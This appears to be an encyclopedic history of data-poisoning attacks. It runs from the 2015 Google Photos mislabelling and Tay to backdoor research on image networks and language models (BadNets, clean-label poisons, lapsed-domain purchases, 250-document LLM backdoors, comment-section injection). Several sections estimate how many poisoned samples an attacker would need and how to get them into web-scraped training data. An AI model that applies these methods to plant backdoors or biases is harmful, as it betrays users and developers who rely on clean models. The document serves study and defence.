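Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduces much of the exchange that followed. Alciné asked what kind of "sample image data" could have led to this result, and said it was happening only with his photos of this friend. Within two hours Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, asked for permission to examine the data in his account. Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for "gorilla". Zunger later wrote that the app should no longer be creating albums with that name. He said searches were "mostly fixed"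 but could still return photos in which the software had not recognised a face.

This first repair wasn't good enough, and Google decided to stop giving the "gorilla" label to any photo, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words to be careful about in photos of people. Alciné told Mashable that the label had disappeared from his app within 15 hours (*Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'*, 2015).

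A later account differs in some details. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, wrote that Alciné had followed a link to a friend's album and found more than 80 photos in the "gorillas" folder, all of which he had taken of a friend at a concert nearly a year before. The 2015 reports describe pictures of both Alciné and his friend in Alciné's own account. Pictures from one concert are likely to share the same person, clothes, lighting and camera, so the 80 or more wrong labels may all have come from the same mistake.

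Later tests suggest that Google never restored the label. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" still worked. In May 2023, reporters tested the app with 44 images for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), and it could not find baboons or orangutans either. The test was too small to rule out ordinary errors, but a Google spokesman confirmed that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. He said the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

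The 2023 test may not describe the current app. In *Ask Photos*, Selier (2024) announced that Google would add a new Gemini-based search to Photos. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* claims that the block was still in place "nearly a decade later", but gives no details of any test.

### What Google said about the cause

In 2015, Google offered only partial explanations. Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015) attributed the error to partly obscured faces and to the different processing that different skin tones need. Colorlines' *ICYMI* (2015) quotes a tweet in which Zunger wrote that the software had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals. Google apologised in an official statement and said that automatic image labelling still needed a lot of work.

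The most specific explanation came eight years later, from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times that the company had put too few photos of Black people in the training data and had missed the problem because too few employees tested the feature before its release. They were in a position to know, but the newspaper did not name them and they were recalling events from years earlier. Google's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied their account. He said the company had since improved its technology, partly by "diversifying our image datasets", which is consistent with their claim about the training data.

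Google appears never to have published what it found in Alciné's account, which network the app used, or which images that network was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot check the former employees' explanation, or any other, against the data.

### What was known about attacks on image classifiers

By June 2015, poisoning was a well-established idea. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had shown in 2012 that a single mislabelled image could badly damage a small classifier of handwritten digits. Researchers were also familiar with adversarial examples, but these are an unlikely explanation for the Google Photos error, because an attacker would have had to alter Alciné's own snapshots before the app labelled them.

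By June 2015, nobody had published an attack designed to make a classifier fail on one group of people. The closest research came five years later, in Jagielski and Severi's *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). It described what it called a new attack, which makes a model fail on one part of its data, and reported that the attack worked on a variety of datasets and models. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger in the picture, so it can affect ordinary photographs taken by people unaware of it. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) places its aim between lowering a model's accuracy in general and causing an error on one known input. An attack on Google Photos would have been of this kind, because the app continued to recognise most other things.

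A crude attempt would have required no research. The pranksters who typed false labels into Google's Image Labeler game and reCAPTCHA understood that computers were using their answers. Someone who wanted Google to confuse Black people with gorillas could have thought to publish many photographs with the wrong caption. Whether that would have worked depends on how Google collected and labelled its training images.

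### Where Google got its training images

Google had offered search for personal photos since 2013, two years before the Photos app. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how a team at the company built it. They started with about 2,000 classes, based on popular labels in the company's earlier photo service, and trained a deep network on 5,000 images per class. They then kept the 1,100 classes that the network recognised most precisely. The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a carefully composed close-up, whereas personal photos are unplanned and cluttered. Rosenberg reported that the network worked well despite this difference, and that its errors were usually ones a person might make, such as mistaking a donkey for a dog.

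This is the closest published link between a set of training images and Google's photo service. But Rosenberg did not list the classes, so "gorilla" may not have been among them. Google could also have replaced both the network and its training data by 2015.

Google also had a much larger internal collection, called JFT. In March 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described it as 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Google's standard network for JFT had been training for about six months. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a later version with 300 million images and 18,291 labels, closely related to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm had assigned the labels by combining "raw web signals", connections between web pages and user feedback. It kept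 375 million of more than a billion image-label pairs, and about 20% of the labels it kept were wrong. Some images labelled "tortoise", for example, showed tortoise-shell glasses.

None of these papers says that Google trained Photos on JFT. *Xception*, a 2016 paper on a new design for image networks, comes closest. It scored networks trained on JFT with a measure that gave more weight to labels common in social media images, because performance on those labels was "crucial for production models at Google". This suggests that JFT had some connection to Google's products, but does not show which ones. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) says that nobody outside Google really knows what JFT contains, since the company never published a datasheet for it. JFT is therefore useful as an example of how Google labelled images at the time, but conclusions about it may not apply to Photos.

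### How many photographs would an attacker need?

If 100 million images are divided evenly among 15,000 labels, each label has about 6,667 images, and 10% of that is 667. An attacker who added fakes to the genuine images, instead of replacing some of them, would need 741 to make up 10% of the new total. With the 5,000 images per class that Google used in 2013, 10% is 500. One person could easily collect a few hundred photographs of Black people and caption them "gorilla".

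However, no experiment shows that 10% of a label's images would be enough, or that an attack would need that many. It is more useful to compare the number of fakes with the number of correctly labelled photographs that resemble them. Sun and colleagues trained their network to give a separate probability for each label, and to treat any label an image did not have as wrong for that image. Under this training, a photograph labelled only "person" makes the network less likely to label similar photographs "gorilla".

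Suppose the training data contain g correctly labelled photographs of a certain kind, such as dark-skinned people photographed in poor light, and the attacker adds m similar photographs labelled "gorilla". If the network cannot distinguish the fakes from the others, it does best in training by giving all of them this probability of being a gorilla:

m / (m + g)

With 667 fakes, the result depends almost entirely on g:

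| Correctly labelled photographs of that kind | Probability the network gives to "gorilla" |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 667 | 50% |
| 200 | 77% |

Kearns and Li's limit depends on the same balance between fake and genuine examples. The shortage of photos of Black people in Google's training data, which the former employees described, would have made an attack easier because fewer genuine examples would have counteracted the fakes. An attacker could have faced even fewer by choosing kinds of photo that were rare in the collection, such as partly hidden faces.

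The formula is a simplification. A large network may memorise individual fakes without generalising from them to new photographs. But if it already cannot reliably distinguish some people from gorillas, the probability starts above zero and an attacker needs fewer fakes. It is also unclear how high the probability had to be before Google Photos displayed a label.

### Getting the fakes into the collection

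The calculation holds only if every fake enters the training data with the label the attacker wants. To attach "gorilla" to a photograph in a collection like JFT, the attacker would presumably have to put it on web pages that used the word. Rosenberg mentions web text and the image's filename among the information available to Google's image search. The attacker could also link these pages to one another and click on the photographs in search results. The links would count as poisoning if they helped determine the labels of training images.

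Google's filtering would have removed some of the fakes. The algorithm that produced the 2017 version of JFT discarded more than 60% of the pairs it started with. If fakes had survived at the average rate, the attacker would have needed to publish about 1,800 to get 667 into the collection. Fakes would probably have survived less often, because the algorithm was meant to keep accurate labels. But it estimated accuracy at least partly from signals the attacker could imitate, so the survival rate is hard to guess.

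The number of images per label also varied enormously around the average of 6,700. In the 2017 version, "flower" had more than two million images, while "train conductor" had 131, and about 2,000 labels had fewer than 20. A tenth of the images would be more than 200,000 for "flower" and 13 for "train conductor". Sun and colleagues do not give a figure for gorillas.

Deep networks also tolerate many wrong labels. If 20% of labels were wrong in the 2015 collection too, the average label would already have had about 1,300 wrong images, twice the attacker's 667. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained on their data performed very well, and suggested that the amount of data could overpower the noise. This tolerance gives some protection against an attacker, but less than it gives against accidental errors. Accidental errors under "gorilla" might include toys, statues, films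 and sports mascots, with too few of each for the network to learn much from them, whereas an attacker's errors would all be of one kind, like the malicious errors that Kearns and Li studied.

The attacker would also have known very little. The description of how Google labelled JFT appeared two years after the incident, though anyone could have read in Rosenberg's 2013 post that the company trained its photo search on images from the web. The attacker could not have known when Google would collect its next set of images. If the network in Photos took about six months to train, as the standard JFT network had, his fakes would have had to be online by late 2014. He could have tested them to some extent by uploading photographs to the older photo search and checking whether searches for "gorilla" returned them, but each test would have meant waiting for Google to train and release a new network.

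Users could also affect the training of Photos directly by deleting wrong labels from their photos, according to The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). This was not much use to an attacker who wanted to spread the label "gorilla", because deleting labels cannot add one. The app was also only about a month old, which left little time for corrections to influence a new network.

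An attack on a system like this was therefore possible in principle and would have taken few resources to attempt. It is much less certain that it would have worked, and later research doesn't settle the question. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found that even the best attacks of 2023 varied widely in how well they worked on different subgroups of the same data, so success against one group is weak evidence of success against another. Researchers did not examine the practical problem of getting bad images into collections gathered from the web until 2023.

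### Explanations that do not require an attacker

A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data is the best-supported explanation, and similar faults in other products make it more plausible. Metz describes a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The services were wrong about 1% of the time for light-skinned men, but for dark-skinned women Microsoft's was wrong about 21% of the time and IBM's 35%. Years earlier, some HP webcams had failed to follow the faces of Black users. It is much easier to believe that several companies made the same oversight than that attackers poisoned all these products.

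Image classifiers of the time also mistook people of any colour for animals. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had released a similar feature in May 2015 that labelled a Black man and a white woman as apes. Zunger said that Google's software had made such mistakes with white faces "until recently", which implies that Google had already noticed and fixed them. A network that sometimes misclassifies people as animals, and was trained on few images of dark-skinned people, could label them "gorilla" without any false captions in its training data.

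Poor testing explains why the error reached the public, but not why the network made it. USA Today reported that African Americans made up 2% of Google's workforce. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 employees tried the app before its release, 20 of them were Black, and the error affected one Black user in a hundred. The chance that at least one of the 20 would encounter it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 200 Black testers, it would be 87%. A company can therefore test a product on a thousand people and still miss a fault like this.

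Racist material already on the web could have contributed. People have long insulted Black people by comparing them to apes, including in online captions and comments. An algorithm that labels images from the text around them could use such a caption to label a photo of a person as an ape, just as it labeled tortoise-shell glasses as tortoises. Many wrong labels of the same kind would have the same effect on the network as an attacker's fakes. This would be accidental contamination, because the people who wrote the captions meant to insult and gave no thought to training data.

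There is no direct evidence that this happened in 2015. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, has since acknowledged the general problem that models learn from real-world data and may "learn or even amplify" the biases in it. She was responding to Kayser-Bril, whose article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes a later test of Google Vision, the company's online image-labelling service. In most cases, putting a dark overlay on a cartoon character's skin made the service label the character as an animal. Skin colour alone could therefore change a label, but either unbalanced data or racist captions might have been responsible.

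Kayser-Bril also suggested that the people who labelled the training images might have deliberately used racist tropes. He gave this as one possible reason for such results from Apple's and Google's systems generally, along with unbalanced data and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness. He offered no evidence that labellers had done this, and wrote that nobody could identify the precise causes without an independent audit. If a labeller had used such tropes to change what the system learned, that would have been poisoning by an insider, who would not have needed to get past any filter.

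How easily a labeller could have poisoned Google Photos depends on which images Google used to train it. Software labelled the main JFT collection, so a racist labeller would have had no direct access to it. But people had labelled about 2.8 million images in a smaller, related set, according to *Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification* (2016). If each image had one label and the images were spread evenly over the 17,000 labels JFT had at the time, each label would have had about 165 images, and a few dozen false labels might have mattered. The images probably had several labels each, which would raise the number of images per label, and no evidence connects this set to Photos either.

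### Is there any sign of an attack?

None of the reports in the Telegraph, USA Today, Business Insider, Mashable, Wired or The New York Times alleges tampering or mentions anyone taking credit for it. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas*, collects 23 news reports on the incident and lists its intent as "Unintentional". This adds little evidence, because software assigned the "Unintentional" label and the reports contain no evidence from the training data.

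Zunger's account of the first repair counts against an attack on the "gorilla" label. He said the photos that still came up afterwards were ones in which the software had failed to recognise a face. False captions might teach a network to label a person as a gorilla, but they would not obviously stop a face detector from finding the person's face. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training images could cause both the wrong labels and the missed faces. This argument assumes that Google used a separate face detector trained on different images, which seems likely, though the company did not say so.

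The apparent rarity of the error is weaker evidence against an attack. Mashable found no similar complaints from other users, and Alciné saw the label only on pictures with one friend. A successful attack targeting photos of Black people in general should have affected many more pictures. But a partly successful attack might have affected only a few, and many users of the month-old app might never have opened the mislabeled album or reported it.

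Google's behaviour is also hard to interpret. An attack would have let the company blame outsiders, yet Zunger blamed the software. In 2018, Google publicly described spammers' attempts to poison Gmail's filter, which suggests it was willing to disclose such attacks. But a company might not want to advertise that strangers could alter its image labels with a few hundred captions. Removing the label would have hidden the error whatever its cause, so that fix does not show whether there was an attack.

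All this makes an attack unlikely, but does not rule it out. Reporters could not inspect the training data, and Google has not said whether it looked for tampering. The best evidence would be the images labeled "gorilla" when Google trained the network, along with the pages they came from and the dates it collected them. Hundreds of photographs of Black people from a few related sites, all posted within a short period, would suggest an attack. The same photographs scattered across old forums would suggest ordinary racism, and finding hardly any would support the former employees' account.

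## Deep networks, web-scale data and language models, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Anyone could talk to it, and Microsoft said these conversations would make it smarter. Users sent it racist and sexist remarks, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), vice-president Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability he did not specify.

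Some of Tay's worst posts were sentences that users had told it to repeat. This was not poisoning, because it exploited a feature without changing anything Tay had learned. But Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. If it had learned them from earlier conversations and then used them on strangers, its users had poisoned it. It could also have picked them up from the conversation it was having, or from the text Microsoft trained it on before the release. Checking Tay's logs for whether the same question got a worse answer after the abuse began might settle the matter, but Microsoft has not published them. The case for poisoning is therefore weaker than for the false votes at Gmail in 2017 and 2018, which were at least aimed at a known source of training data.

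Tay may nevertheless have made companies worry about poisoning, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for the paper, and more of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most.

### Poisoning a deep network

Meanwhile, researchers were trying to extend the 2012 attack on support vector machines to deep networks. The attack requires an exact solution to the training problem, but deep network training usually stops before reaching one.

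In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang took Inception v3, a large pre-trained image network, and retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. Because the last layer is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, they could estimate how a tiny change to any training photograph would affect the answer for a particular test photograph.

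The network classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of the 591, Koh and Liang tried to make the retrained network get it wrong by altering one of the 1,800 training photographs too slightly for people to notice. They succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering another training photograph changed the network's answers for 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

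Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, attacked all the layers together. Their method trains the model for a limited number of steps, then goes backwards through those steps to calculate how changing a poisoned image would have altered each one. This works even if training stops early. They tested it on a convolutional network, the usual kind of deep network for images, with more than 450,000 weights. The network learned to recognise the digits 1, 5 and 6 from 1,000 images, to which the researchers added 10 poisoned ones.

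The first attack on a whole deep network showed that the calculation was feasible, but the network's error rate rose only slightly, and not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues thought deep networks might be more resistant than other classifiers, though they had tested only one small case.

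In another experiment, they tried to make a linear classifier of all ten digits read 8s as 3s. The 2012 attack had not targeted a particular mistake. With poisoned images making up less than 4% of the training data, the share of 8s that the classifier misread rose from about 20% to 50%, and it read most of these as 3s. The attack hardly affected the other digits.

### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built networks that behave normally unless a chosen mark appears in the picture. In their scenario, a customer pays another company to train a network. A dishonest trainer controls all the data, labels and training settings, but the customer will reject a network that does badly on their own test images.

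One of their networks read handwritten digits and was trained to read each digit as the next one up when a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. It did so for more than 99% of marked images but misread only 0.48% of unmarked ones, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. The attack worked when marked images made up as little as 10% of the training data.

They also trained networks on 8,612 images of American traffic signs. These networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a chosen sticker as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on unmarked signs was within three percentage points of that of a network trained on unpoisoned data. The researchers then put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. One of the networks classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

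Backdoors can also survive some retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a user might do after downloading it. The retrained network classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of marked ones.

These experiments changed how people thought about testing. An ordinary accuracy test will detect poisoning that makes a network commit many more mistakes, but it will miss a backdoor unless the test data happens to include the trigger. The attacker in *BadNets* had far more power than someone who can only contribute data. Later in 2017, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, showed that this weaker attacker needed only about 50 poisoned examples.

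### Images with the right labels

Gu and colleagues put wrong labels on their marked images, so a person checking the data might have noticed them. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues developed an attack that works even if a reliable expert labels every image. The red herring attack of 2006 had already misled a worm detector with correctly labelled worms, and Koh and Liang had left the labels of their altered photographs unchanged.

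A deep network converts a photograph into a list of features, and its last layer uses those features to decide what the photograph shows. Shafahi and colleagues made images that people would see as, for example, a dog, but whose features almost matched those of a particular photograph of a fish. An expert labels such an image "dog". Training then moves the boundary between the classes to put the image on the dog side, and the fish photograph ends up on that side too, so the network classifies the fish as a dog. The attacker doesn't alter the fish photograph or need to see the training data, but does need to know the network and its weights.

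| Experiment | Layers trained | Poisoned images | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, dogs and fish | Last only | 1 of 1,800 altered | 57% |
| | | 2 altered | 77% |
| | | 10 altered | All but 1 of 591 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, dogs and fish | Last only | 1 added to 1,800 | 100% of 1,099 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, birds and dogs | All | 50 added | About 60% |

The 100% success rate depended on favourable conditions. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, even a strange one. In the experiment with birds and dogs, Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a smaller network. In a similar test with a single poisoned image, the attack failed because the earlier layers learned to distinguish that image from the target. Using 50 different poisoned images made this harder for the network, but the attackers also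 had to blend a faint copy of the target into each one. The poisoned images still made up only about 0.1% of the training data.

Each of these attacks targeted one chosen photograph and barely changed the network's overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them as training data.

### Buying lapsed web addresses

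In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how poisoned images could get into training data. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The image at an address may change after the list is compiled. Some of the domain names also expire, and whoever buys one controls what appears at its addresses.

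Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have spent $60 to gain control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. A larger share of the links in older datasets had expired. FaceScrub, released in 2014, lists about 100,000 pictures of celebrities' faces, and VGG Face, released in 2015, lists 2.6 million. For $10,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.8% of the images in FaceScrub and 0.2% of those in VGG Face.

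Those prices are for 2022. Fewer of the domains would have lapsed in 2015, when both lists were new. FaceScrub's list also includes a hash of each image (a code computed from the file's contents), so anyone who checks the hashes will notice a substituted image. Carlini and colleagues did not put poisoned images at any of the addresses, and their estimates cover access to the data, not the effect on a trained model.

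They also examined Wikipedia, which many developers copy from periodic snapshots. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if an editor reverses it on the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in a snapshot.

### 250 documents

Language models also learn mostly from the web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which would be difficult to insert into the data.

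Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest, which were all of the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that amount. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

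The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

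A constant number of poisoned examples can be enough despite Kearns and Li's theorem, which limits the share of malicious examples a learner can tolerate. The adversary in that theorem has to match the number of genuine examples that contradict his. If a trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, nothing in the clean data contradicts the backdoor, so adding more clean data dilutes it very little. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would help to offset any dilution.

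The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was poisoned. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and found that its relative increase on clean text was approximately

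Δ(ε) ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and training time. If the model's loss changed smoothly with ε, a would generally be 2. The poison would shift the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat around the best weights, like the bottom of a bowl, the damage would grow with the square of that shift. The exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers.

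They explain this with a simplified regression model in which a few examples have extreme values, which are rarer when a parameter q is higher. The model's exponent is a = q/(q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a = 2 − 2/q if examples far outnumber features. For q = 3, an attacker with a hundredth as much poison would do about 1/16 of the damage in the first case and 1/460 in the second, compared with 1/10,000 if a were 2. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their results do not contradict the finding about 250 documents.

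Within days, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that the finding undermined some of the industry's conventional wisdom. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described it more narrowly, as a result about simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

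### From web comments to finished models

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that strangers add to web pages would reach a model's training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the usual steps for preparing training data. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the substituted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate of 0.13% for the share of all pages where added text would reach the training data.

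At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get text into 250 training documents, which Graf and colleagues consider practical with automated commenting. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text used in that experiment, and nobody has shown that they are enough to plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false or biased claims.

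Comments could nevertheless give an attacker wider access than Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues calculate that the 6.5% of Wikipedia an attacker might alter equals about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection. That would make Wikipedia about 4% of Dolma, but Graf and colleagues put its share of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3, at only 0.067%. The versions differ, and one figure measures text while the other counts documents, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap. If the lower figure is more accurate, poisoning Wikipedia affects much less of the training data than the earlier estimate suggests.

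Graf and colleagues also poisoned models' training data with text biased towards one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The models came to favour the chosen company, and the effect was roughly the same at every model size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

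Backdoors may last longer than biases of this kind. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes models trained to write computer commands issue a planted command when a trigger appears. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived three kinds of later training on clean data, though a different design of poisoned data produced a much weaker backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the planted command on a set of ordinary requests, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor.

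The experimenters suspect that larger models are better at retaining a backdoor, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a bias. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a general preference but hardly ever contain the trigger. The experiment on computer commands poisoned 0.1% of its training data, over 600 times the share that backdoored the model with 13 billion weights in the 2025 study. That experiment therefore does not show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive.

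### Incidents and official recognition

By October 2026, no developer appears to have confirmed that outsiders had poisoned the pretraining data of a released language model. A suspected case from March 2025 shows how hard such poisoning would be to confirm. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, in a third of its tests. But several of the chatbots cited the network's articles, which suggests that they found the claims by searching the web and may not have learned them in training. Tay had likewise repeated a user's sentence without having learned from it.

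Governments have addressed data poisoning without waiting for a confirmed case. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats poisoning as one of three main classes of attack on systems that classify or predict, alongside evasion and attacks on privacy. It separates availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning from "model poisoning", which changes the model directly. The Berkeley group's 2006 classification also used the terms "availability" and "targeted". For generative models, such as chatbots, NIST lists data poisoning among attacks on the supply chain. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be able to resist data poisoning, among other attacks, where appropriate.

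### How researchers date their own field

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled systems that generate worm signatures. Gu and colleagues wrote in *BadNets* that people first considered attacks on machine learning "in the context of statistical spam filters" and later extended them to intrusion detectors. The two accounts are compatible because Gu and colleagues were describing all attacks, not only poisoning. Their examples begin with messages designed to evade a filter, which people were discussing by 2002, and then turn to corrupted training data.

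Battista Biggio co-wrote three different accounts of the early history of poisoning attacks. In 2012, he, Nelson and Laskov named only anomaly detectors as earlier targets. In August 2017, Muñoz-González, Biggio, Fabio Roli and others began their history with the theory of malicious errors, which they called "overly-pessimistic". They credited the first practical poisoning of two-class classifiers to the SpamBayes attack and to Kloft and Laskov's work on anomaly detectors. In *Wild Patterns*, from December 2017, Biggio and Roli dated the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010.

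These accounts differ partly because they served different purposes. The 2012 paper had to show that attacking support vector machines was new, and a short list of simpler targets made the advance look larger. The August 2017 paper separated practical attacks from proofs about an all-powerful adversary because its contribution was a practical method. Biggio and Roli wanted to correct histories that begin in 2014 with adversarial examples and overlook a decade of work in computer security. In 2026, Halder and colleagues still went back only as far as the 2012 attack on support vector machines for their example of early work on poisoning.

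Vocabulary also influenced which work researchers found. Neither *BadNets* nor the history by Muñoz-González and colleagues mentions the fake customers that O'Mahony and colleagues added to recommender systems in 2002. Papers on those attacks usually used the term "shilling", so a search for "poisoning" would have missed them.
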